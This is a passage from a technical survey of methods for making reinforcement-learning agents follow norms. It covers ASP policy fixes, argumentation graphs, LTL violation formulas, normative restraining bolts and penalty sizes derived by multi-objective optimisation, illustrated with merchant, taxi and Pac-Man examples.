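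The taxi always headed for safety when it should have, but it often failed to deliver the passenger because it waited too long at a safe place. It still often violated the duty to be safe, since it could not reach the shelter instantly.

The program can also penalise an agent during training, but only for choosing an action with more violations than the best one available. In a normative deadlock, the least bad action therefore carries no penalty, so the car in the one-way road would have no reason to turn off earlier, which it does under NGRL.

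### Planning a way round a violation

An agent may also have to follow a norm introduced after its training. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that obeys traffic law but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining the car to slow down takes time. A supervisor could enforce the new norm immediately, but it checks only the next action. Adam and Eiter instead use an ASP solver to plan several steps ahead and correct the learned policy where necessary, and they call the result a policy fix.

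For a norm Φ, let p(Φ, s, t) be the penalty for violating it in state s at time t. A policy fix at time t is a policy π′ with the lowest total penalty in the worst case:

$$\pi' = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\pi''} \ \max_{\sigma \in Tr(\pi'',t)} \ \sum_{t'>t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$$

Tr(π″, t) contains every course of events that could follow if the agent adopted policy π″. Among policies with equal penalties, the fix favors actions with high learned Q-values. It stays close to the original policy in this sense, but may still change many actions.

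Finding an exact fix is usually too slow, because the plan has to work however the environment behaves. Adam and Eiter therefore plan only k steps ahead, carry out the first step or two, and plan again. They use ASP to do this in two parts:

1. The first part guesses a sequence of k actions and works out where they take the agent.
2. The second part checks the sequence against every possible behaviour of the environment.

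Adam and Eiter illustrate the check with a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Suppose the agent is in cell 1 of a corridor and a frog is in cell 3. If both move to cell 2, the frog dies. An ordinary ASP constraint would accept the agent's move because the frog goes the other way in at least one answer set. Adam and Eiter instead use saturation, a technique that accepts a plan only if no move by the frog leads to a violation.

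In their experiments, they weighed penalties against reward instead of giving norms absolute priority, so that the agent would not get stuck when no compliant plan existed. On grids of 100 by 100 cells, with the program considering everything within five cells of the agent, the averages were:

| Steps planned | Plants killed, no frogs | Time per step | Plants / frogs killed, with frogs | Time per step |
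|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 0 ms | 4.00 / 2.80 | 47 ms |
| 1 | 6.0 | 268 ms | 1.90 / 1.12 | 424 ms |
| 2 | 5.3 | 270 ms | 1.80 / 0.82 | 508 ms |
| 4 | 3.5 | 283 ms | 0.90 / 0.76 | 1,424 ms |
| 6 | 2.7 | 411 ms | 1.02 / 0.66 | 6,528 ms |

According to Adam and Eiter, planning a single step amounts to using the normative supervisor. Planning six steps more than halved the number of plants killed compared with planning one, and took only about 50% longer. Planning takes much more computation when there are frogs because the solver has to consider all their possible movements. With a smaller window of three cells, planning four steps took 469 ms, and the agent killed almost as few plants and frogs as with the larger window. In Pac-Man, the average planning time never exceeded 54 ms.

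These times depend on careful encoding. The program has to generate the instances of its rules before solving. Comparing the agent's position with a frog's on this grid can take (100 × 100)² = 100 million instances per time step, but comparing columns and rows separately takes only 100² = 10,000 for each.

Adam and Eiter also tried the method on a router that stores copies of popular content. The norms forbade keeping news for more than 10 time steps and deleting government content less than 20 time steps old. The router's original policy was a standard rule that deletes whatever has gone unused for longest, which shows that the method does not require a learned policy. In one of the five scenarios, the fixes reduced violations of the news norm from 2,352 to 128 and of the government-content norm from 99 to 0, but the number of requests the router could answer from its store fell from 10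 to 7. In another scenario, government content alone filled the store, and 88 of 95 violations remained.

The planner needs a model of how the environment can change, while the supervisor needs only labels for the current state. For Gardener, someone had to write rules for how frogs move and where walls stop them. If the rules left out a possible move, the check would approve plans that could kill a frog. The rules also contain no probabilities, so when the planner looks for the worst case, it gives a one-in-a-million accident the same weight as a likely one.

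The original method ranked actions using a table of Q-values. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* ("on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms"; Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended it to agents that use neural networks and integrates the fixes into the network's policy. This could reduce the need for planning after training, since the agent would already have learned some of the fixes.

Neufeld and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that OFTEN-DEEPRL also needs an abstract model of the environment, and that both methods cover only maintenance obligations, which an agent must satisfy at every moment. "Do not kill living things" is a maintenance obligation, but "deliver the parcel by noon" is not, because the courier can comply at any time before the deadline. ASP itself is less limited, and ASP encodings of contrary-to-duty obligations already exist.

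### When the parties disagree about a norm

The methods above all assume that someone has settled what the norms are and when they apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz at the University of Luxembourg, notes that people can agree on the norms and the facts but still disagree about whether a norm applies. Its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, therefore lets several stakeholders put forward arguments, such as the passenger, the police and the manufacturer in the case of a self-driving taxi.

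The system represents the dispute over a norm as a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which arguments attack which. The facts of the current state determine which arguments are available. In the standard theory of argumentation, an argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it is rejected, and it is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it.

In the example of the right turn on red, the manufacturer attacks the ban on proceeding with the argument that the driver is turning right and the road is clear. If a cyclist is half a metre away, the police attack that argument. Nothing attacks the police's argument, so it stands, the manufacturer's falls, and the ban applies. Without the cyclist, the police have no argument, so the manufacturer's stands and defeats the ban. DDL gives the same verdicts, but it treats all the rules as one person's work, while the graph can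 also record who made each argument.

The graph does not guarantee a fair result. If the manufacturer adds that the distance sensor is unreliable, that claim defeats the police's argument about the cyclist, and the driver may turn unless someone objects. Two arguments that attack each other can also leave the question undecided, as two DDL rules of equal strength do.

π-NoCCHIO combines three earlier systems. Jiminy, which Alcaraz names as the model for the supervisor, uses stakeholders' arguments to determine what an agent may do. Alcaraz considers its reasoning costly, because it needs many inference rules and has to construct the graphs. A second framework, AJAR, turns the judgements of several judges into rewards, but lets the agent trade them against its task. For ethical values that may be reasonable, Alcaraz argues, but norms are obligations and not preferences to bargain over. He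 therefore takes the learning method from NGRL, which gives norms priority.

The arguments thus affect the agent only through the numbers it receives in training. Alcaraz tested the architecture with a taxi in several environments and compared two ways of giving norms priority when the agent selects an action. The taxi's norms include bans on speeding and on stopping on the road, each with its own graph of exceptions. An auditor can use a norm's graph to see why the norm applied in a given state, but not to see what the agent learned from the resulting penalties.

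Someone also has to supply the arguments. Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph. This could save designers a lot of work, but, as with learning norms from demonstrations, common violations could be treated as permitted. If most drivers speed on an empty road at night, ARIA may report an exception that the law does not contain. A designer can at least inspect the graph and delete the mistake, which is harder with a learned reward function.

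### Checking a whole policy

All these reasoners evaluate an action or a short plan, whereas *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* examines the agent's policy at design time, using the logic in which an agent's duties depend on the rewards it can expect. The designer writes down the obligations the agent should have, which can include probabilities. One algorithm then uses model checking, a systematic search of a mathematical model, to check whether the agent has those obligations. A second changes an existing policy to meet them.

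DDL cannot directly express an obligation about probabilities, and SPINdle cannot establish whether a policy satisfies one. A supervisor can record violations in thousands of test games and still miss a rare state, whereas a model checker covers every state in its model. However, the model checker needs the transition probabilities, which Q-learning agents usually lack, and an error in those probabilities could invalidate the result.

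The logic also derives the agent's obligations from its rewards, whereas in DDL a ban on proceeding at a red light follows from the written rule, whatever the agent gains by crossing. A badly designed reward can therefore give the agent the wrong obligations, and a failed check can reveal this before the agent is deployed. After training with a prover, the check could also show a designer whether the penalties have made the agent's best course of action lawful.

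## Obligations with deadlines and penalties that depend on history

A courier who has to deliver a parcel by noon can drive away from the address at eleven without breaking any rule. Whether the courier complies depends on what the courier does over the whole morning, but the normative supervisor builds its theory from one state and one action.

DDL offers three obvious ways to write the duty:

- $\textit{parcel} \Rightarrow_O \textit{deliver}$. The prover finds a violation at every step from pick-up to delivery, even with hours to spare.
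- $\textit{noon} \Rightarrow_O \textit{deliver}$. A courier who delivered the parcel at ten violates the norm at noon by not delivering it again.
- $\textit{noon} \Rightarrow_O \textit{delivered}$. This gives the right verdicts if *delivered* is a label that stays true after the delivery.

With the last rule, the prover no longer deals with time. Someone has to write code that records the delivery and passes it on as a label, just as the Pac-Man supervisor had to record whether Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost.

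The learner needs the same memory. Suppose the courier's state contains only its position and the time. Being at the depot at noon then brings a penalty in some episodes but not others, depending on whether the courier delivered the parcel that morning. Q-learning averages these outcomes into a single value, so the agent cannot learn that the penalty came from an undelivered parcel.

### Three kinds of duty

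In 2007, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, sorted deadlines by several features, including whether the duty is one of maintenance or achievement. Later work on learning agents distinguishes three kinds of obligation:

- A punctual obligation applies at each moment when its condition holds. Cyclists must wear a helmet whenever they ride.
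- A maintenance obligation starts with a trigger and then requires something at every moment until a deadline. A driver carrying frozen food must keep the freezer shut from loading until arrival.
- An achievement obligation also starts with a trigger, but the agent only has to do the required thing once before the deadline. The courier's duty is of this kind.

An obligation's deadline can be any event. In one version of Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues required the character to eat a ghost before his score reached 100.

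The names for types of obligation vary between publications. Neufeld's dissertation uses "maintenance" for what later papers call punctual obligations. It sets aside achievement obligations, such as the duty to go shopping when your spouse asks you to.

### A logic for sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. It adds these operators to ordinary propositional logic:

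| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\bigcirc\varphi$ | φ is true at the next step |
| $\Diamond\varphi$ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| $\Box\varphi$ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| $\varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi$ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

LTL applies to infinite sequences. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) has the same operators but applies to sequences that end, such as one episode of a game.

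Researchers in safe reinforcement learning already had methods for training agents to satisfy formulas like $\Box\neg\textit{danger}$, which means "never enter a dangerous area". If they could write norms as such formulas, they could use the same methods to train agents to follow norms.

### Why no formula is an obligation

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, objects to the obvious translation of "p is obligatory" as $\Box p$, because people can break an obligation without making the norms inconsistent, whereas $\Box p$ is false once p fails. Under this translation, the rule "if p is obligatory and you have not done p, then apologise" becomes $(\Box p \land \neg p) \rightarrow \dots$, whose condition can never be true.

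Permissions cause a stranger problem. Deontic logic usually treats a permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so if obligation is $\Box$, permission has to be $\Diamond$. Governatori tests this on a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
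3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. It has a defence for the personal information but not for the medical information, because it never had permission to collect either. In the translation, however, the permission in the third section becomes

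$$\Diamond\textit{personal} \rightarrow \Diamond\textit{medical}$$

The company collected personal information, so $\Diamond\textit{personal}$ is true, and it follows that $\Diamond\textit{medical}$ is true. This is supposed to mean that the company may collect medical information, so it appears to have gained an exemption from one rule by breaking another.

Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example only rules out reading "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which nobody should have expected to work, and does not show that LTL is unsuitable for specifying norms.

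*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) partly supports both positions. It proves that no LTL formula can represent an obligation itself. Suppose a formula X means "p is obligatory" and is true of exactly the sequences of events that comply with the obligation. Then ¬X should mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every sequence complies with it and ¬X must be true of every sequence. A sequence that complies with the obligation would therefore make both X and ¬X true, which is impossible.

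The proof assumes that the negation of the formula must represent the negation of the norm. A designer who only wants to tell compliant from non-compliant behaviour can drop that requirement. For the obligation to do p when q, $\Box(q \rightarrow p)$ is true of exactly the compliant sequences, although it does not mean that anything is obligatory. Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification.

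### Compiling norms into formulas

The compliance specification for a single norm is easy to write, but LTL has no equivalent of a defeater or a superiority relation, so the designer has to build each exception into the condition of the rule it limits. LTL also has no counts-as rules, and it has no operator for "obligatory", so a formula cannot make one duty depend on another. To express "if you are obliged to stop, signal", the designer has to list all the circumstances in which stopping is obligatory.

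Neufeld and colleagues automated this work by running a prover for DDL on every possible set of labels before training and forbidding each set that produced a violation. In a small example from the dissertation, one ought to save electricity in an empty room, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The labels *on* and *empty* give four sets to check, and only the set with both labels produces a violation. The resulting constraint is $\Box\neg(\textit{on} \land \textit{empty})$, which no longer mentions saving electricity. As with the normative filter, the number of prover runs doubles with each added label.

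Norms about actions were harder because the methods for training agents on LTL formulas usually read only state labels. The algorithm therefore has to describe an action by its effects. In the merchant game, extracting wood became "there is a tree here now and wood here at the next step". But that also describes walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies, so a ban on extracting wood could stop the merchant from walking there.

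The translation did not capture contrary-to-duty obligations. The pacifist merchant must avoid dangerous areas, and must negotiate if it is in one. A formula that requires full compliance reduces to $\Box\neg\textit{at\_danger}$, and since the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area, the merchant cannot leave the area around its home. Neufeld and colleagues also tried a weaker specification, under which negotiating makes up for entering a dangerous area. The ban then has no effect, and the best permitted route goes through both dangerous areas. They worked out these routes by hand because the tool they wanted to use for training was still under development. They did run the DDL supervisor, and it kept the merchant out of the one dangerous area it could avoid.

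### Suspending a norm for a price

A single formula for all the norms is useless when the agent cannot satisfy it. Every policy then has the same probability of full compliance, namely zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, had already addressed this by keeping the norms separate and giving each one a weight. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares its rooms with a person:

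| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

Each norm is an LTL formula, which the program converts into an automaton that changes state as it reads each step's labels. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. When it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the step and stays in its current state, and the robot incurs a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. The robot plans to minimize the total penalty, with later penalties counting for less.

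A single injury makes a formula like "never injure anyone" permanently false, so an agent that only tried to satisfy it would have no reason to be careful afterwards. Allowing the agent to suspend the norm solves this problem, because it incurs another penalty for every further step in which it does so.

If a dangerous mess lies in the next room and the person is talking, the robot can interrupt with a warning for a penalty of 5 or risk a penalty of 40,000. On these weights, and ignoring discounting, 8,000 steps of interrupting are as bad as one step of letting someone be injured. The method therefore settles conflicts between norms that concern different propositions, which a DDL ranking cannot do. However, the robot needs to know the transition probabilities of its environment, and Kasenberg and Scheutz do not deal with permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

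### Describing the breach

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead followed an idea that the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958. Anderson defined obligation without a special operator, by saying that something is obligatory if failing to do it necessarily leads to a sanction. For a learning agent, the sanction can be a penalty, and the formula only has to describe the failure that triggers it.

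In the following formulas, A is what the agent must do or keep true, B is the trigger and d is the deadline:

| Obligation | Violation formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | $\Diamond(B \land \neg A)$ | At some step B is true and A is not. |
| Maintenance | $\Diamond(B \land (\neg d \,\mathsf{U}\, \neg A))$ | After B, A becomes false before the deadline has passed. |
| Achievement | $\Diamond(B \land (\neg A \,\mathsf{U}\, d))$ | After B, the deadline arrives and A has not happened. |

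The exact definition of U matters in boundary cases. A courier who hands over the parcel at the step when noon arrives is late, because the formula only requires A to be false at every step before d. If the episode ends at half past eleven with the parcel still in the van, there is no violation, because the deadline never arrives.

### From a formula to a penalty

To attach penalties to these formulas, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the restraining bolt, a technique that De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues described in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) and named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. An authority writes the formulas using its own features of the world, which can differ from those the agent uses for its task.

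Neufeld and colleagues replaced the rewards for satisfying a formula with penalties for matching a description of a violation, and called the result a normative restraining bolt:

$$\Psi = \langle L, \{(\psi_1, -r_1), \dots, (\psi_n, -r_n)\} \rangle$$

L is the labelling function, each ψ is a violation formula and each r is a positive number. The bolt works as follows:

1. Before training, a program converts each formula into an automaton with an initial state and at least one final state. The automaton reaches a final state when the events so far satisfy the formula, which means that the agent has violated the norm.
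2. The program adds the current state of every automaton to the agent's own state, so the learner's state becomes $(q_1, \dots, q_n, s)$.
3. At each step, every automaton reads the labels of the agent's state and the action it takes, and moves to its next state.
4. Whenever an automaton reaches a final state, the agent loses the corresponding r from its reward.
5. The program then resets that automaton.

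With $F_i$ for the final states of automaton i and $\delta_i$ for its table of moves, the reward is

$$R'(q_1, \dots, q_n, s, a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i:\ \delta_i(q_i,\, L(s) \cup \{a\}) \in F_i} r_i$$

Ordinary Q-learning can handle this reward because the penalty depends only on the learner's current state and action. That state includes the states of the automata, which record everything relevant about the past. No prover runs during training, since finding an automaton's next state takes only a table look-up. The automata take actions as well as labels as input, so a ban on extracting wood can be written directly in terms of the extraction action.

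The reset is necessary because the automaton cannot otherwise leave a final state. Without it, an agent that had broken a norm once could break it again without penalty, or would still be penalized after it had stopped. The automaton for a punctual or achievement obligation returns to its initial state. The automaton for a maintenance obligation returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. If a driver leaves the freezer open for five steps, the bolt penalizes all five. If the automaton returned to its initial state instead, the bolt could not penalize the driver again until the next loading.

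### One deadline, step by step

Neufeld and colleagues tested an achievement obligation they called "early". Once the merchant has been at home, it must reach the market before sunset. The violation formula is

$$\Diamond(\textit{at\_home} \land (\neg\textit{at\_market} \,\mathsf{U}\, \textit{sundown}))$$

and the penalty is 50. The automaton needs three states, which we can call idle, pending and violated. Being at home before sunset moves it from idle to pending. From there, reaching the market in daylight takes it back to idle, while sunset takes it to violated. Two shortened journeys show how it works:

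| Step | Long route | Automaton | Penalty | Short route | Automaton | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at home | pending | 0 | at home | pending | 0 |
| 1 | at a tree | pending | 0 | on the road | pending | 0 |
| 2 | at a rock | pending | 0 | at the market | idle | 0 |
| 3 | on the road, sunset | violated, then idle | −50 | | | |
| 4 | at the market, dark | idle | 0 | | | |

The merchant correctly receives no penalty for stopping at the tree and the rock, because at those steps it could still arrive on time. The penalty comes at step 3, and Q-learning passes it back through the pending states. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value at the start is −50 × 0.9³ = −36.45, so the merchant takes the long route only if the wood and ore outweigh this discounted penalty. In the experiment, the trained merchant took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived before sunset.

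After the reset, the bolt gives a late merchant no further reason to go to the market, though the merchant still wants to sell its goods. Governatori and colleagues also classified deadlines by whether the duty persists afterwards. A late tax return is still due, but there is little point in delivering a birthday cake the next day. In a normative restraining bolt, whether the duty persists depends on the labels, which a designer could easily overlook. Suppose the courier's trigger is "there is a parcel in the van" and the deadline label stays true all afternoon. The automaton returns to its initial state, detects both labels and registers a new violation, so the courier is penalised at every step until the parcel is gone. If the trigger is instead the moment when the order comes in, the courier is penalised once and can then keep the parcel without further penalty.

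The automaton also cannot distinguish between orders that have the same label. If two such orders arrive, a single delivery returns it to idle, so each parcel needs its own label and formula.

Extra formulas can make the learning problem larger. A punctual obligation adds no states, because its automaton is always back in its initial state after the reset. An achievement obligation like "early" doubles the number of states, since the agent has to learn separate values for idle and pending. Ten such obligations could multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

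### Why rewarding compliance went wrong

Describing violations is useful because rewarding compliance, as the original restraining bolt could, gives the agent an incentive to make the episode last longer. The specification $\Box(B \rightarrow A)$ is true as long as B never happens, so an agent under that bolt collects a reward at every step in which it isn't breaking the norm, including steps to which the norm doesn't apply. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles.

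They work through an example in which extracting wood is forbidden. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on the way to the market. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers. It can obey the ban and deliver only ore, or ignore the ban and deliver both. It can also stay where it is and keep trying to escape from the bandits, which never succeeds, until the damage ends the game after 15 attempts and costs it 50 points. The following values use γ = 0.9. The middle column follows from their formulas, with a reward of r for each compliant step. The last column shows the same plans with a penalty of r for the violation instead:

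| Plan | Value with rewards | Value with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obey and deliver ore | 75.37 + 6.51r | 75.37 |
| Ignore the ban and deliver both | 143.04 + 5.86r | 143.04 − 0.66r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.29 + 7.94r | −10.29 |

With rewards, obeying beats ignoring the ban only if r is above 103.14, but it beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 59.99, so no reward meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's task. With a penalty, any r above 103.14 makes the merchant obey, and staying with the bandits is never attractive.

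A newer technique, published by Xiao, Li and Wang in 2024, trains neural networks on an LTL formula. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2026 that it also rewards compliance and so carries the same risk of procrastination.

### The other merchant experiments

In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues also trained the merchant on two sets of punctual norms, with 5,000 episodes for each. The formulas for the familiar "pacifist" norms were:

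$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi_1 &= \Diamond\,\textit{at\_danger} && \text{penalty } 5 \\
\psi_2 &= \Diamond(\textit{at\_danger} \land \textit{attack} \land \neg\textit{unload}) && \text{penalty } 120
\end{aligned}
$$

The merchant unloaded in the dangerous area that it could not avoid and went around the other one. The contrary-to-duty obligation, which a single LTL formula had not captured, worked here because each norm has its own penalty. Fighting in a dangerous area incurs a penalty of 125 at that step, while unloading there incurs a penalty of 5. Neufeld and colleagues point out that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area because it had already incurred the penalty for the first.

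The penalty for violating the secondary obligation is 24 times that for violating the primary one, although nobody would consider fighting back 24 times as bad as entering the area. The penalties seem to reflect how much the merchant has to give up to comply, and complying with the secondary obligation means handing over all its goods. Neufeld and colleagues found the values by trial and error, and they might not work on another map.

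The "environmentally friendly" norms forbade extracting wood but permitted it if the merchant had none yet. A permission in a normative restraining bolt is a formula with a positive reward that cancels the penalty:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi_3 &= \Diamond(\textit{at\_tree} \land \textit{extract}) && -100 \\
\psi_4 &= \Diamond(\textit{at\_tree} \land \textit{extract} \land \neg\textit{has\_wood}) && +100
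\end{aligned}
$$

The merchant extracted wood exactly once. Using a reward to offset the penalty for a permitted action needs more care than using a DDL defeater, which can block a prohibition but never rewards an action. If the designer left *at_tree* out of the permission, a merchant without wood would earn 100 points for extracting ore, which was never forbidden. The reward also has to match the penalty. If someone later raised the penalty to 150 and left the reward at 100, the merchant would lose 50 points for the permitted extraction.

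As in the earlier merchant games, chance played no part, so the results do not show how reliable the method is when outcomes are uncertain.

### What the prover used to do

The pacifist formulas no longer contain the word *negotiate*. A normative restraining bolt has only regulative norms, so whoever writes the formulas first has to apply definitions such as "unloading counts as negotiating". If singing also counts as negotiating, they have to change ¬*unload* to ¬*unload* ∧ ¬*sing* and make the same change in every other formula about negotiation.

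The right turn on red becomes

$$\Diamond(\textit{red} \land (\textit{straight} \lor (\textit{right} \land \textit{near})))$$

This is correct and easy to check, but it merges the ban, the exception and the definition of safety into one condition, so it is as hard to revise as a hand-written penalty function. A bolt has no superiority relation, so a priority between norms must also be encoded in the conditions or the penalties.

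In return, the bolt gives each norm its own automaton, which makes it easier than in NGRL to tell which norm an agent has broken. But an auditor would still have to trace an unexpected penalty back to the law without the prover's log of rules and exceptions.

A designer could divide the work between the prover and the automata. Before training, the prover would run on each set of labels and each action, as it does for the normative filter, and store institutional facts such as "the merchant is negotiating". The automata would read those facts as labels and keep track of triggers and deadlines. Definitions would stay in one place, and the prover would not have to reason about time. The amount of computation would still be exponential, as it is for the filter, and a duty that arises from another duty would still need its own formula if either has a deadline.

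## Choosing penalty sizes for several norms and training neural networks with them

In norm-guided reinforcement learning, every violating step receives the same penalty, so changing the size of that penalty does not change which policies score best on the norms. A normative restraining bolt has a separate penalty for each norm, so the relative sizes of the penalties affect which violations the agent will commit to avoid others.

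Making every penalty enormous does not help when norms conflict. Suppose a merchant must reach the market before sunset and must stay out of dangerous areas, and the deadline has priority. It has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short route | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Long route | 80 | 0 | 2 |

The merchant should take the short route, which meets the deadline and passes through fewer dangerous areas than the long one. Let r₁ be the penalty for missing the deadline and r₂ the penalty for each dangerous area, and ignore discounting. The short route is worth 30 − r₂ and the long one 80 − 2r₂, so r₂ must exceed 50. Staying at home is worth −r₁, so r₁ must exceed r₂ − 30. If a cautious designer sets r₂ to 100 and r₁ to 60, the short route is worth −70 and staying at home −60, so the merchant stays at home and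 misses the deadline, which breaks the more important norm.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two of the researchers, says that tuning the first normative restraining bolts by trial and error was unwieldy, especially for resolving conflicts between norms.

### Deriving penalties from a ranking

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) calculated the penalties instead of finding them by trial and error. The designer ranks the norms, and a program works out penalties that enforce the ranking. Each norm becomes a separate objective, measured by the discounted number of times the agent violates it. The best policies have the fewest expected violations of the highest-ranked norm. Ties are broken by expected violations of the next norm, and so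 on down the ranking, and then by performance on the task.

The program finds the penalties in three steps:

1. It computes every policy that is optimal for some choice of positive penalties, with the weight of the task reward fixed at 1. These policies form part of what mathematicians call a convex hull. All three of the merchant's plans belong to it. A plan that entered two dangerous areas for a reward of 40 would not, because the long route earns more for the same violations.
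2. From these policies, it selects the one that is best under the ranking, π\*.
3. It looks for the smallest penalties that make π\* better than all the others.

The third step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Write $V_x^{\pi}(s)$ for the task reward that policy π can expect from state s and $n_i^{\pi}(s)$ for its discounted number of violations of norm i. The program minimises $r_1 + \dots + r_N$ subject to

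$$V_x^{\pi^*}(s) - \sum_i r_i\, n_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_x^{\pi}(s) - \sum_i r_i\, n_i^{\pi}(s) + \varepsilon$$

for every other policy π from the first step, where ε is a small positive margin. If all episodes start in the same state, the inequality only has to hold there.

For the three plans above, r₂ comes out just over 50 and r₁ just over 20. The more important norm gets the smaller penalty because the merchant already earns money by going to market. The experiment by Neufeld and colleagues had a similar result. They ranked the deadline above the ban on dangerous areas, and the program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With the ban alone, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, went round a second dangerous area where it could have collected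 more resources, and reached the market before sunset.

The program also derived penalties for the "pacifist" norms of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload during an attack. Trial and error in 2024 had produced values of 5 and 120. The derived penalties are lower, as expected, because the calculation searches for the minimum.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the derived penalties respects the ranking. If the norms never conflict, a maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. This improves on counting non-compliant steps, which penalised three violations in one step the same as one. The proofs cover only optimal policies, and an agent that has not finished learning may not have one.

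The learner could instead be given the ranking directly, as in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. But Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, on which the Q-learning update rests, does not apply to such problems. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes proofs that its algorithms converge, so Tercan and Prabhu are too sweeping when they describe the few existing methods as heuristics without guarantees, which may never reach the goal. With derived penalties, the agent can use ordinary Q-learning on a single sum.

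*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also argues that there is generally no straightforward way to express strict priority in a single reward. Neufeld and colleagues can do it because they calculate the penalties for one finite environment. On a different map, the same penalties might not enforce the ranking.

### Changing the norms, and the cost of the calculation

The agent learns a separate Q-function for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 and later restore it. In one test, the norms forbade the merchant from extracting wood, but after 15 steps a new permission let it extract wood when it carried none. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and took none after that. Such a change may require new penalties, but the algorithm only has to solve the linear program again, not repeat the computationally demanding first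 step.

This flexibility may have a limit that the test was too simple to reveal. Neufeld and colleagues' formula defines each Q-value on the assumption that the agent will continue with the policy it originally learned. If a change in the norms requires a very different route, the old Q-values may not lead the agent to it, and retraining could give a better policy.

The first step uses convex hull value iteration, which updates whole sets of possible values for each state where ordinary value iteration updates one number. In the worst case, the set of policies can grow to

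$$|Act|^{|S|}$$

where |Act| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With five actions and 100 states, that is about 10⁷⁰. The states of the automata multiply |S|, so norms with deadlines make the problem larger still. For the merchant's deadline and ban, the calculation took about two and a half hours on one core of a server and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The program runs it only once, before training, but the merchant's map is tiny and there were only two norms.

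### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority would cause problems even if the calculation were easy. In their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Since any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, the best policy under the ranking is to ignore the passenger and stay parked, however small the risk on the road.

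The lexicographic agent that refused to leave its starting position in the full-sized Pac-Man maze had behaved this way. In a deterministic game like the merchant's, an agent can often eliminate violations of the top norm and still have several policies to choose from. But when outcomes are uncertain, two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk of violating that norm, so it can determine every choice and the norms below it have no effect.

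### Searching for penalties

The method that Neufeld and colleagues presented in Lisbon in July 2026 keeps the restraining bolt but gives up both the exact calculation and the strict ranking. A program tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each, and scores their behaviour in test games:

$$\zeta = \frac{\bar{R}}{R_{\max}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} b^{\,w_i}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{v}_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right)$$

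R̄ is the agent's average task reward, and R_max is the highest possible reward. For norm i, v̄ᵢ is the average number of violations per game, and vᵢ^max is the largest possible number. The rank wᵢ is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base b, which is at least 1, sets how strict the priority is. At b = 1, the task and all the norms have equal weight. Sherali and Soyster showed in 1983 that a large enough base reproduces a strict ranking.

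The program uses this score only to decide which penalties to keep. The agent never receives the score, and during training it still learns from the task reward minus the penalties.

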